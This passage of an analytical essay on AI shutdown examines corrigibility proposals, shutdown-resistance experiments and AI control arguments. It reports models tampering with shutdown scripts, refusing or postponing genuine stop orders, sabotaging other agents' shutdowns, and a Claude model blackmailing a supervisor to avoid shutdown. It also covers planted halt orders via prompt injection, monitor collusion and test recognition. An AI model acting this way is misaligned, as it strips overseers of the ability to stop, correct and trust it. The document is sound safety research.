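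Arrangements made in advance pose a further problem. Suppose the agent will soon learn whether its week will be good or bad. Before finding out, it may gain by building a helper that will resist shutdown only if the news is good. Late shutdowns then tend to coincide with good weeks, which makes the outcomes under late shutdown look better without making those under early shutdown look worse. Thornley accepts that neutrality permits this and relies mainly on such helpers taking substantial resources to build. A robot probably would, but an agent that writes software might need almost no resources to write a script that restarts it under certain conditions.

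### Training agents to be neutral

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024), Thornley, Roman and colleagues tried the idea on simple agents in gridworlds, small maps where an agent moves around collecting coins. Their training method reduces the reward each time the agent repeats a run length it has already chosen. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026), Cullen, Garland and colleagues extended this to larger neural networks and language models. Each agent faces the same situation 32 times and can't remember which lengths it chose before. This prevents it from alternating between lengths, so its best policy is to choose one at random and then do as well as possible within it.

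On maps they hadn't seen in training, the gridworld agents scored 11% and 18% higher on usefulness than ordinary agents, depending on the training algorithm. The researchers hadn't expected this and suspect that the randomness stops the agents from memorising the training maps. The result doesn't answer Thorstad, though, because usefulness here means the share of available coins an agent collects in the game length it chose. An agent that picks a short game with only one coin and collects it gets the maximum score.

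A longer write-up, *Towards shutdownable agents*, covers two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In training, each prompt offered a good and a bad option for a short run and for a long one. Qwen began by giving the long run a probability of 0.995 and ended at 0.487, while almost never picking the bad option of either length. The researchers then tested both models on 500 prompts of a new kind, in which a model could accept a lower score at every length to make early shutdown less likely:

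| Model | Average chance of paying to delay shutdown, before | After | Prompts where paying was the likeliest choice, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62 | 0.30 | 59% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.42 | 0.23 | 53% | 0% |

Training on simple choices between lengths carried over to choices about odds, which is encouraging, but how good the results are depends on how a model turns its probabilities into actions. Neutrality requires that a model never give anything up to delay shutdown. Qwen would do so on about 1% of prompts if it always took its most likely option, but on about 30% if it sampled from its probabilities.

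In control tests where delaying shutdown improved the score at every length, the trained Qwen favoured delaying it, as it should under the theory. Llama had become reluctant to influence shutdown even then. That is the safer way to err, but it suggests that Llama had learned something cruder than neutrality. In an earlier version of the experiment, an even smaller Llama model could delay shutdown by influencing a human overseer, and training reduced how often it did so from 91% to 47%.

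All of this took place in toy settings with written options. The researchers plan to move on to agents that operate computers and websites, where no option is labeled as delaying shutdown.

### Training by instruction and example

Developers of commercial models mostly use a more direct method. They write down how the model should behave, give it examples of that behaviour, and reward answers that match. The rules can cover shutdown explicitly. In January 2026, for example, Anthropic published a constitution in which it asks its Claude models to give very high priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight, even above their broader ethical judgement. Claude may object or refuse to help with something it finds wrong, but it shouldn't lie, sabotage its work or try to escape monitoring to get its way. One of Anthropic's reasons is that imperfect training could leave a model with mistaken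 values.

In the inequality, this kind of training mainly raises I, how much the agent minds the means of resisting. For the agent with much to gain, raising I from 10 to 90 moves the threshold from 0.38 to 1, so resisting is no longer worthwhile even if success is certain. But this holds only while the prize stays at 90. If the agent later finds an opportunity worth 200 to it, the threshold drops to 0.54, even though I is still 90.

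The aversion also has to cover all forms of shutdown resistance. Thornley pointed out in 2024 that an agent can defeat a shutdown button in many ways besides blocking it, such as giving people misleading arguments, making a decoy button or getting another agent to help. If trainers penalise only a few of these, the agent might learn to dislike those few rather than resistance in general. Developers can't yet inspect a model well enough to be confident which aversion it has learned, and compliance with stop orders in tests varies widely between models.

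A 2023 theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar gives a very pessimistic version of this worry. As Thorstad explains it, they assume that training settles an agent's goals only for situations the agent has met, and that all goals consistent with training are equally likely. In a new situation, swapping two rewards turns a goal that favours shutdown into an equally likely goal that favours continuing to run, if the agent is patient enough. The more ways there are to continue, the more of these alternative goals there are, so the chance that the agent favours shutdown can become arbitrarily small.

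Thorstad thinks the assumption of equal likelihood is implausible. It would imply that an agent that had learned not to steal garden snakes had at best an even chance of leaving an unattended albino snake alone. Modern models learn general features such as theft, which carry over to new cases. This is a good objection to the theorem, but a company can't use it to predict how far a particular lesson will carry over. A purchasing agent might well recognise hacking the permission settings as resistance, but not a truthful, well-timed warning about halted production. Thorstad accepts that including plenty of shutdown requests in training may be sensible.

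### Corrigibility in an agent with the wrong values

The main attraction of corrigibility is that it is supposed to work even if the agent's other values are wrong. Thornley's paperclip agent has a terrible goal but still lets people turn it off. The write-up of the language-model experiments describes POST as a failsafe in case of misalignment. For a company that can't tell whether its agent is aligned, corrigibility is therefore a direct alternative to a capacity limit, which is supposed to work whatever the agent wants.

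The agent in the off-switch game defers because it cares what people value, so a flaw in that concern also weakens its reason to stop. Indifference and POST don't rely on this concern. Even so, a corrigible agent with bad values is safe only in that people can stop it, and it may, for example, squeeze small suppliers for months before anybody notices.

The other condition is that training made the agent corrigible. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the agent's values are wrong, and a 10% chance that its corrigibility is defective if its values are right. If the two faults are independent, the chance of both is 3%. But the same training usually produces both traits, so whatever damaged one may have damaged the other. If corrigibility fails in half the cases where the values are wrong, the chance of both is 15%.

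How much protection this gives therefore depends on whether corrigibility is easier to instil than good values. Thornley expects POST to be easier, because trainers can easily observe how long a run lasts and so give accurate rewards, and because a simple condition is more likely to carry over to new situations. *Towards shutdownable agents* acknowledges that POST might prove as hard to instil robustly as alignment, which would make it a poor failsafe, but does not test how the two compare.

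## What shutdown experiments reveal about motives

Nobody can yet read an agent's motives directly, so most evidence about them comes from telling agents to stop and recording what they do. Early results looked alarming, but later tests suggest that models often misread the order or put their task ahead of it, which are different problems from wanting to stay switched on.

### Maths problems and a shutdown script

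In a well-known Palisade Research experiment, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models maths problems to solve. Each model had to run a command to get its next problem. After a shutdown notice appeared, running the command again would shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems, for example by tampering with the shutdown script. According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

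The researchers then added an instruction to allow the shutdown. Resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72% of runs. When the instruction explained that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task, Grok 4's rate fell only to 67%. The rate fell to 2% when the instruction put shutdown above "literally any other instruction".

The position of the instruction also mattered. Developers usually put their most important rules in the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that outrank whatever the user types. But *The Law of Stop* recounts that when Schlatter and colleagues moved the instruction there, most models became more likely to resist. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models simply weigh each instruction by the authority behind it.

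These tests are good evidence that capable models will sometimes defeat a shutdown mechanism, and that some will do so after an explicit instruction to allow it. They are much weaker evidence of why models do this. Thorstad adds that the tests used a single task in which nothing harmful was at stake, and that most of the resistance after clear instructions came from Grok 4. He thinks the results for the other twelve models might count against widespread resistance. That's fair for models that received the instruction. Without it, o3 and GPT-5 resisted most of the time, and a company could easily forget to include it.

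### The dispute over ambiguous instructions

Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about which instruction took priority. For *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, they rebuilt the environment from Palisade's published transcripts and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro through it 1,000 times under each condition. In their version, the model had to submit all its answers at the end, so an early shutdown would waste the work it had already done.

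The model counted as compliant only if its very next action was to run the command that triggered its own shutdown. If it looked around the file system first and then ran the command, it failed the test.

| Conditions | Immediate compliance by Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|
| No advance warning about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning that a shutdown notice may appear, with an instruction to comply | 84% |
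| Shutdown takes priority over everything else, and the model should keep running the command | 100% |
| As above, but the model will also be wiped and replaced by a newer one | 100% |
| Original instructions, with the shutdown order arriving after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every one of 500 runs under each of the last three conditions.

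In the 93% of runs not counted in the 7%, Gemini often tried to submit its answers early or save its results rather than sabotage the script. Some of the 16% of failures in the second condition were more serious, such as renaming the script or removing its permission to run. In all of these failures, the model's written reasoning mentioned finishing the task or at least not losing its progress.

Some failures were mistaken attempts to comply. Gemini occasionally did nothing because it interpreted inaction as the way to accept the shutdown. The instructions that brought compliance to 100% specified both the top priority and the action to take, so the experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed.

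Palisade published its own follow-up while the Google DeepMind team was writing up these results. Palisade had also tried clearer instructions, but some resistance remained. The Google DeepMind researchers then tested Palisade's prompts in their own environment, where they reduced resistance less than the team's own prompts did. The two groups agree on most of the facts. Clearer instructions greatly reduce resistance, and how much remains depends on the wording. The Google DeepMind researchers concluded that the environment is too sensitive to wording to give strong evidence of a drive for self-preservation. They see the results as a warning about accidents and don't claim their instructions would work elsewhere.

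Their conclusion about self-preservation seems right, but it shouldn't reassure a company much. A manager who has to stop an AI purchasing agent in a hurry probably won't have tested the wording of the shutdown instruction in 1,000 simulated runs. Even with no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 0.3%, and that estimate applies only to the model and situation tested.

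One commenter on the post argued that ambiguity was the wrong explanation. The model may well have worked out that shutdown would stop it from finishing, but given more weight to an explicit instruction not to resist. If so, the instruction suppressed one result of this reasoning without changing the reasoning itself. The commenter expected such reasoning to get stronger as models are trained on longer tasks, and doubted that developers could write a separate rule for every harmful plan it might produce.

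One of the researchers replied that a narrow kind of self-preservation is enough to explain the results: a model protects itself because shutdown would interrupt an assigned task. The researcher said a general kind, in which a model tries to keep running whatever its instructions, was possible but not needed to explain the data. The reader thought the narrow kind was worrying enough, because an agent that finds a reason to stay on in each new task will behave much like one that always wants to stay on. They disagreed mainly about control. The researcher thought that if developers can state limits in plain language and models reliably obey them, the worst long-term goals become much easier to avoid.

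The distinction matters less for an agent that runs for a long time. The purchasing agent's task of keeping the warehouses stocked never ends, so even a narrow reason to protect itself until the task is done would last indefinitely.

### Interrupting ordinary coding work

Results from a maths quiz with a shutdown script may not carry over to normal work, because the situation is so odd. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Elliott Thornley (2026), built the tests in *ShutdownMod* from ordinary software jobs instead. They cut off a recording of a coding agent at work, inserted an order to stop, and asked a model to continue from there.

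The model could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or ask whether the order was genuine. To make the last option possible, the researchers signed each order with a cryptographic key. The model's instructions identified the trusted operator's key, and the test program would check the signature if the model requested it.

The jobs came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs; Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks; and SWE-chat, a collection of recorded sessions between developers and coding agents. The researchers took 50 jobs from each and tested seven models with six orders at ten points in each job, for a total of 63,000 tests. One order just told the agent to stop. The others cited an emergency halt by a human overseer, a production outage, a scheduler's signal, a cancelled task, or a token budget that was 95% used up (tokens are the units of text that a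 model processes).

Across all seven models, non-compliance was highest on Terminal-Bench 2, at 3.6%, compared with 1.4% on SWE-chat and 0.8% on SWE-bench Verified. Non-compliance varied much more between models. Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weights model, failed to comply in 11.7% of its tests on Terminal-Bench 2 but only 0.9% on SWE-bench Verified. DeepSeek V4 Pro reached 8.5% on Terminal-Bench 2, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 did not exceed 0.3% on any source. The three sources used different interfaces and scoring rules, so the differences between sources may not be due to the tasks.

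Non-compliance was lowest across all three sources when the order said that the task was cancelled and that nobody would use the agent's changes, which left little reason to finish them. This fits an agent that continues mainly to complete its task, but the six orders differ in several ways at once, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of this difference.

Many of the failures were mild. Postponing and refusing, which the instructions listed among the available replies, made up 70.5% of the failures on SWE-chat. On the two benchmarks, most failing models kept issuing commands, which the test program recorded without running.

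Some failures were hardly resistance. Qwen failed on 18.2% of the plain stop orders in SWE-chat, by far its worst result there. In nearly half of the explained failures on those orders, almost all of them Qwen's, the reply contained an acceptance of the order and no request for extra time, followed by the command for postponing.

Other failures are harder to excuse because they came after the test program had confirmed that the order was genuine. These made up 60.8% of the failures on SWE-chat and roughly 300 of about 1,200 failures across all three sources.

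### What the models gave as reasons

Biyani and colleagues used a separate AI model to sort the failing replies by the reason they gave. The table shows the percentage of sorted failures from each source:

| Stated reason | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order seems suspicious | 7.8 | 38.6 | 20.7 |
| The task comes first | 12.0 | 22.0 | 25.8 |
| The work is nearly finished | 14.4 | 5.4 | 8.0 |
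| Accepts the order but chooses to postpone | 1.8 | 0.0 | 18.5 |
| Reads the order as a deadline | 4.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| No reason given | 52.1 | 23.9 | 9.1 |
| Other | 7.8 | 9.3 | 17.1 |

Models' reasons for ignoring a shutdown order also varied with the kind of order. On Terminal-Bench 2, models that ignored the production outage order mostly called it suspicious, while those that ignored the scheduler's signal most often put the task first. The budget warning sometimes made a model hurry. Although one such warning included an instruction to stop at once, Kimi K3 responded, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

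If agents resist because they want to finish, they should resist more as the end gets closer. That happened on SWE-bench Verified, where non-compliance rose from 0.3% when the shutdown order came in the first tenth of the recording to 1.2% in the last tenth. DeepSeek's rate rose from 1.6% to 6.1%. Late in the recording, agents also claimed more often that the work was nearly done.

On Terminal-Bench 2, by contrast, the overall rate peaked at 4.5% around the middle and fell to 1.9% at the end. Qwen's rate fell from 21.6% to 2.9%, largely because it called the order suspicious less often. On SWE-chat, the rate stayed between 1.2% and 1.5%.

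These positions count messages rather than hours or progress, and the SWE-chat sessions involved at most 60 tool calls. They can't show how an agent would respond after six months of running a company's purchasing.

### Orders an agent cannot verify

Agents often have good reason to be suspicious of an order to stop. Attackers can hide instructions in a file or web page, hoping an agent will obey them. This is called prompt injection. If an agent obeys every order to stop, anyone who can plant text in its data can stop it.

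Before adding signatures, Biyani and colleagues tested the same orders as plain text that the models could not verify. On Terminal-Bench 2, Fable 5's non-compliance rate was 23.0% with plain text and 0% when signatures were available. Qwen's was 47.5% with plain text and 11.7% when signatures were available. Over three quarters of the failures in the plain-text tests were silent, meaning the model never registered a stop, rather than postponing or refusing.

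These comparisons exaggerate the effect of signatures, because the scoring changed too. In the main tests, a reply that neither stopped nor did any work counted as undecided. In the tests without signatures, every reply that didn't register a stop counted as non-compliance. The middle two columns below apply this stricter rule to both sets of tests:

| Model on Terminal-Bench 2 | Non-compliance with signatures, as reported | Did not stop, with signatures | Did not stop, without signatures | Planted orders obeyed, out of 32 |
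|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 26.1% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 28.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 5.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 1.2% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 0.6% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 6.1% | 23.0% | 1 |

Six of the seven models still stopped more often when they could check the order's signature, but Fable 5's failure rate rose from 6.1% with signatures to 23.0% without them, rather than from zero. DeepSeek stopped much less often when it could check, perhaps because the extra procedure gave it more ways to get its reply wrong. Half of Fable 5's failures without signatures came from the budget warning, which it failed to obey 70% of the time.

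The last column comes from a test of the opposite failure, obeying a halt order that should be ignored. The researchers planted the overseer's emergency halt in files and query results that the agents read during their tasks. Gemini stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Qwen in none. Biyani and colleagues conclude that, unless agents can check where an order comes from, reducing one failure increases the other.

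Their figures suggest that this trade-off isn't inevitable. The rates for genuine orders average over six wordings, but the planted orders used only one. When the operator sent the same emergency halt without a signature, Kimi and DeepSeek always obeyed it and Fable 5 obeyed it 96% of the time. All three ignored most of the planted copies, so they must have used other clues, such as where the text appeared. With 50 genuine and 32 planted orders per model, the exact rates are uncertain, but a gap between 96% and 3% is far too large to be chance. Gemini and Qwen fit the trade-off much better, since Gemini obeyed nearly everything and Qwen ignored all the planted halts but also 18% of the genuine ones.

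### Agents that protect other agents

In spring 2026, Yujin Potter and colleagues at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz reported that models would deceive people, steal data and commit sabotage to keep other AI models from being shut down, a behaviour they called peer preservation. Fortune (2026) noted that this matters to companies that have begun using one agent to supervise another, because the supervisor may have to shut the other down.

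The researchers suggested several explanations, according to a later article in Fortune (2026). The models might be imitating how people protect those they care about, or they might have a general aversion to harming other agents. Some outsiders were not convinced that loyalty explained the behavior. Peter Wallich of the Constellation Institute said more cautiously in Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) that "models are just doing weird things" that deserve to be better understood.

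A later study by Thilo Hagendorff's team and others at the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford found similar behaviour in groups of agents. According to etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026), agents sabotaged another agent's shutdown in 38.3% of runs across 17 models, compared with 8.4% of control runs. The researchers gave the agents no task to finish and only asked them to explore their environment. Sabotage was more common when the shutdown seemed final or more agents were involved, and less common when the agent facing shutdown was a stranger.

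Forbidding the agents to interfere reduced sabotage only partly. Giving them an unrelated task stopped it almost completely, and presenting shutdown as routine also reduced it considerably. In the maths experiment, by contrast, having a task led models to resist. An idle agent told to look around may tamper with a shutdown script because it is the most interesting thing it finds, while a busy agent has no reason to touch it.

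The agents often used emotional language, and even spoke of murder, according to the headline of Stuttgarter Zeitung's interview with Hagendorff, *KI-Agenten sabotieren ihre eigene Abschaltung und sprechen von Mord* (2026). Such language doesn't show whether the agents had a real aversion to shutdown, because models learn from a great deal of fiction and argument in which people talk about switching off machines this way.

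### What a compliance rate measures

Such a test estimates q, the chance that an agent tries to resist, when resisting is easy. In the maths experiment a model only had to edit or avoid a script, and in *ShutdownMod* it only had to send the wrong reply. A calculating agent that resists when success is nearly certain has a resistance threshold below 1, but the test doesn't show whether the threshold is 0.9 or 0.1. To find out, researchers would have to vary the agent's chance of success, which neither Google DeepMind's researchers nor Biyani and colleagues did.

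Compliance is also hard to interpret, because the agent had little to gain by resisting. A model that gives up a maths quiz when told to may behave differently when it has more at stake. Pressure also seems to increase resistance. *The Law of Stop* mentions a benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios in which models resisted shutdown at a rate of roughly 16%, well below the rates in dilemmas designed to put models under pressure.

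An agent with a low average rate of resistance can still resist every time in one rare situation, such as when the only manager who understands the permission settings is away.

Tests also differ in what they count as resistance. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) includes a scoring rubric under which an agent may offer to finish tasks, export data or write handover notes, as long as it doesn't try to delay or cancel the shutdown. Under Google DeepMind's measure, an agent would have failed for saving its results before shutting down. If the purchasing agent responded to a shutdown order by listing its open orders for its successor, it would pass the first test but might well fail the second, even though most managers would find the list useful.

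Neither measure detects an agent that prevents a shutdown order from being given. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown would score as fully compliant in their tests.

Recognising a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, may also change how models behave. Biyani and colleagues had two outside models estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. For the benchmark tasks, the average estimate was above 0.9 even before the stop order appeared. For the SWE-chat sessions, it rose from 0.43 before the order to 0.79 afterwards, so the order made real work look much more like a test. But the outside models also gave an average of 0.81 to a separate set of transcripts from real use, so their estimates are clearly too high. The estimates also don't show what the tested models believed.

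Evaluation awareness can raise or lower the measured rate of shutdown resistance. The usual worry is that a model that recognises a test will behave better than it otherwise would, so the test will understate resistance. Gemini's reasoning in the maths experiment suggests that the opposite can also happen. In 89% of the runs where it failed to comply after an advance warning, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge. One of the Google DeepMind researchers compared this to an escape room, where a player who hears that taking the key will end the game might reasonably suspect another puzzle. To correct for evaluation awareness, researchers would need to know whether it had raised or lowered the rate.

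### Three causes that need different fixes

An agent may fail to stop because it doesn't understand the order, because it wants to finish its task, or because it has a goal of persisting. Its stated reasons are weak evidence, since they may not describe what caused the behaviour. A better approach is to remove the suspected cause and see whether the behaviour changes.

Misunderstanding is the explanation with the most evidence of this sort. Telling Gemini which instruction took priority and how to comply ended its resistance, and most models stopped more reliably when they could verify an order. A company can fairly easily sign its stop orders, state in advance that they outrank the task, and specify exactly what the agent should do when one arrives. The purchasing agent that restarts because it mistakes a stop order for a crash needs a clearer signal, and retraining its goals would not address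 that mistake.

An agent attached to its task understands the shutdown order and knows it is genuine, but continues anyway. Some of the 300 or so failures after a successful check in *ShutdownMod* fit this description. In one, Kimi confirmed a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because it had finished its fix but not yet submitted it. Resistance like this should disappear once the task is over, as it did when Google DeepMind's researchers moved the shutdown order to the end. One remedy is to train the agent to be willing to leave work unfinished. Another is to reduce what it loses by stopping, for example by automatically saving its progress and passing it to a successor that will continue the work.

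A goal of persisting would give an agent a reason to resist even a clear order after its work was done, especially if the shutdown was permanent. The evidence that models have such a goal is mixed. In a test that Anthropic reported in 2025, Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. As Thorstad recounts, it threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post cited the same line of research as a sign that models resist even without a specific goal. The Stuttgart and Oxford results also partly fit a persistence goal, because the agents had no task to protect and the permanence of the shutdown mattered, but those agents were protecting each other. However, Gemini, o3 and o4-mini accepted being wiped and replaced once their instructions were clear.

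All of these experiments used models as their developers had trained them, and most supplied the goal in the prompt. Biyani and colleagues point out that their tests therefore provide little evidence about agents that acquired a bad goal in training, which might resist more. They propose testing models that researchers have deliberately trained to be misaligned. One of the Google DeepMind researchers also expected stronger resistance if the conflicting goal came from training.

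Clearer orders and better handovers wouldn't help much with an agent like that, because it already understands the order and cares about more than its current task. Its developers would have to change its goal or make sure that resistance fails. They might also struggle to detect such an agent, since it would have good reason to pass any shutdown test it recognised.

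## Why capacity limits are said to work whatever the agent wants

If an agent might hide its goal and pass every shutdown test, its owner can still try to make sure that any resistance would fail. The argument for relying on this has four premises:

1. Nobody can yet confirm that a capable agent is aligned.
2. An agent that cannot defeat an interruption will not defeat one, whatever its motives.
3. People can measure an agent's ability more reliably than its motives.
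4. People can keep that ability low enough at a bearable cost.

If all four hold, capacity limits put the same upper bound on the risk that an agent defeats an interruption, whether or not the agent is aligned.

### A ceiling on the risk

A company that knows nothing about an agent's motives knows nothing about q, the chance that the agent tries to resist, except that it can't be more than 1. The agent's chance of success, p, is therefore a ceiling on the risk:

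chance of a defeated interruption = q × p ≤ p

Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that the company restricts its purchasing agent's logins and budget until p, the chance that an attempt to resist shutdown would succeed, is 0.05. Even if the agent is certain to resist, the risk is 5%, and no change in its motives can raise it.

Now suppose the company leaves the agent's access alone, so that p is 0.9, and relies on a motivation fix. If the fix worked, q is 0.01, and if it failed, q is 0.5. The company thinks there is a 20% chance that it failed. Then:

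q = (0.8 × 0.01) + (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.108

risk = 0.108 × 0.9 ≈ 9.7%

The fix probably worked, but the risk is still almost twice the 5% ceiling, and nearly all of it comes from the one in five chance that the fix failed. To get the risk down to 5% without limiting the agent, the company would need to estimate the chance of failure at about 9% or less. It could reasonably do so only if it had good enough evidence about the agent's motives. With both the fix and the limit, the risk would be about 0.5%, assuming the limit doesn't change the agent's willingness to resist.

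The ceiling is harder to work out when p varies. Suppose again that the agent's chance of success is 70% in the one week in ten when a key manager is away, and 10% in other weeks. If the order is equally likely to come in any week and the agent can't influence the timing, the ceiling is the average, 16%. But if the agent can get the handover postponed until the manager's holiday, the ceiling is 70%.

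The ceiling also applies to each order separately. If the company pauses the agent 20 times a year, and the agent resists every time with a 5% chance of success, there is a 64% chance that at least one pause fails. If the company notices the first failed attempt and permanently retires the agent, the agent gets only one try, so the ceiling for the whole year is 5%.

### Planning for compromised employees

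Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt set out the reasoning behind this argument in *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* (Redwood Research, 2024). They are mainly concerned about scheming, in which an AI secretly acts to improve its chances of eventually seizing power. They describe two defences. Alignment here means ensuring that models aren't scheming, and control means preventing a catastrophe if they are. A scheming model can cause a catastrophe only if both defences fail. They wanted developers to invest at least about as much in control as in alignment.

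They compare this to corporate security. It is too hard to make sure that no employee is compromised, so a company that takes security seriously assumes that some are and tries to prevent them from doing serious damage. For example, it might not let the same clerk add a new supplier and approve that supplier's first invoice, even if it has no reason to distrust the clerk. *AI Control and Why AI Security People Should Care* (Shlegeris, 2025) likewise recommends treating AIs as potential insider threats.

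The comparison is weaker in one respect. A company can usually rely on most of its staff to watch the few who are compromised. But Carlsmith points out that copies of the same model are likely to be aligned or misaligned together. A company with twenty purchasing agents running on one model should therefore plan for all twenty to be compromised at once.

Shlegeris and Greenblatt think ability is easier to measure than motive because testers can search for the worst an AI could do. They look for ways the AI might defeat the safeguards, train the AI to carry out these attacks, and measure how often the attacks work. They have more time than the AI, know more about the safeguards and can learn from failed attempts. If they can't find a good attack, the AI probably can't either. Good behaviour is much weaker evidence about motives, because the AI might be behaving well only to seem aligned.

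They don't expect these measurements to be very accurate. If the measured chance of catastrophe from a scheming AI were below 1%, they would guess the real figure was more like 5% to 20%. An error that large could reverse the comparison between the limit and the fix, since a 20% ceiling is worse than the 9.7% risk from the fix alone.

Shlegeris and Greenblatt guessed that control would take perhaps 10% of a developer's resources by the time AI had doubled the speed of the developer's work. Shlegeris later told 80,000 Hours that about 40 measures, none of which seemed very hard, would probably prevent most of the problem. But he had become much more doubtful that developers had the time or willingness to implement them.

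The argument applies only to AIs of limited ability. Shlegeris and Greenblatt think ensuring safety from wildly superintelligent AIs will require alignment or something similar. They hoped that control would work for the first AIs able to speed up safety research dramatically, and that developers could use those AIs to prepare for more powerful ones.

### How much tests can reveal about motives

In 2024, Shlegeris and Greenblatt wrote that existing techniques could not establish whether a model was scheming. Anthropic gave a similar hypothetical example, in which developers had circumstantial evidence that a model was not strategically deceptive but could not make a simple case for this.

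Two agents with different goals can get identical results on every test. For example, one might always stop when told to, while the other stops only if it sees signs of a test. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) showed formally that if an agent's behaviour can depend on some signal that it is being tested, a finite set of behavioural tests cannot identify one hypothesis about its alignment as correct. The tests can only rule out hypotheses that don't fit the results, and those that remain may predict very different behaviour outside the tests.

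A model can create the same problem without being deceptive if it has merely learned quirks of the testing format. Santos-Grueiro showed that such models can exist by training Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, to comply perfectly when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation but not when the prompt only implied one. The experiment doesn't measure how common the problem is. Santos-Grueiro still regards behavioural tests as informative because passing them is necessary, though not sufficient, evidence of alignment.

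Suppose the company runs 50 shutdown tests on its purchasing agent and the agent passes all of them. If an agent whose fix failed would recognise every test and behave well, the company has no reason to lower its 20% estimate that the fix failed. But suppose such an agent would fail to recognise one test in ten and would resist in half of those. Its chance of passing all 50 would be about 8%, compared with about 61% for an agent whose fix worked and that resists 1% of the time. The chance that the fix failed drops to about 3%, and the risk without any capacity limit drops from 9.7% to about 2.3%.

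That is well below the 5% ceiling, so evidence about motives can sometimes reassure a company more than a capacity limit can. But the calculation assumes that each test gives the agent a fresh chance to slip up. If all 50 tests have the same telltale phrasing, an agent that recognises one may recognise them all. The company would need separate evidence about how often its agent recognises tests.

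Recent experience gives some reason for doubt. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR mainly disagreed about how sensitive the alignment tests were, because the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results. The tests had also missed some minor misaligned behaviour, which made METR think there might be more like it.

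OpenAI had a similar experience with a model trained for long-running tasks. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), limited internal use revealed new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and improved the model's alignment and monitoring before restoring limited access.

But imperfect evidence about motives can still support a judgement about risk. Anthropic had METR and an internal team review an earlier pilot report on sabotage risk. Both questioned parts of the report's argument and evidence but agreed with its assessment of the risk level.

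Evidence about motives is also hard to separate from evidence about ability. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 combined expectations based on earlier models, the results of the alignment assessment, and a claim that the model was unable to undermine that assessment. It based this last claim partly on the model's limited reliability on complex tasks. Shlegeris and Greenblatt similarly relied on inability in 2024. The only way they knew to confidently rule out scheming was to show that a model wasn't capable enough to do it, which they thought was true of GPT-4.

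Premise 1 therefore seems right if "confirm" means ruling out every dangerous alternative. The premise becomes harder to reject as agents get more capable, because a company can no longer assume its agent is too incompetent to fake good behaviour. But a company doesn't need certainty. In the example, it needs to get the chance of a failed fix below about 9%, and tests that the agent can't easily recognise might be enough.

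### What it means to say an agent cannot resist

Premise 2 is trivially true if "cannot" means that success is impossible, but in practice it usually means that success is unlikely. Carlsmith warns that saying what an AI "can do" may hide how likely it is to succeed. For example, somebody might be able to rob the local drug store and get away with it, but the difficulty still affects whether they try. An agent with a 5% chance of defeating an interruption "can" defeat one in this sense, so the company still relies on the agent's motives to keep the risk below 5%.

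Carlsmith uses the term "vulnerability to motivations" for cases where people accept that an AI has a dangerous option with a non-trivial chance of success, and rely partly on it not wanting to take that option. How small a chance counts as trivial depends on the stakes. A 5% chance might be acceptable if the risk is that the purchasing agent keeps running for another week, but it would not be if the risk is that an AI permanently escapes human control.

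Any estimate of p also depends on the assumptions behind it. Suppose the company arrived at 0.05 by assuming that the agent's login expires each Friday. The estimate would be wrong if a busy manager renews every login on the list without reading it, or if the agent has already obtained a second login. Shlegeris and Greenblatt acknowledge that untrusted models could defeat each of the control measures they considered under some conditions. They were optimistic because it seemed very hard for a model to get around all of the measures at once, though they admitted that this belief was hard to justify briefly.

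The estimate also has to cover the best attempt the agent could make, including any preparation before the order arrives. An agent determined to stay on could spend months studying the permission settings, while one with no such wish might never learn how they work. If the company measures p by watching how an unmotivated agent responds to a surprise order, the figure will still depend on the agent's motives.

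If the company uses a second AI agent to decide whether to renew the purchasing agent's login, the limit depends on the second agent's motives, even if it seems not to depend on the purchasing agent's. Carlsmith describes how an AI that is supposed to monitor another might knowingly approve its dangerous behaviour. The two might not need to communicate if each could guess what the other would do.

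Shlegeris and Greenblatt's optimism depended on weaker models being trustworthy. They were confident that GPT-4 wasn't scheming, so developers could use it to check the work of stronger models. They would have been much more pessimistic if every model smarter than GPT-3 had been colluding against people. The claim that limits work "whatever the agent wants" is therefore most convincing when the people and systems enforcing the limits don't share the agent's motives.

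### A ceiling is not a forecast

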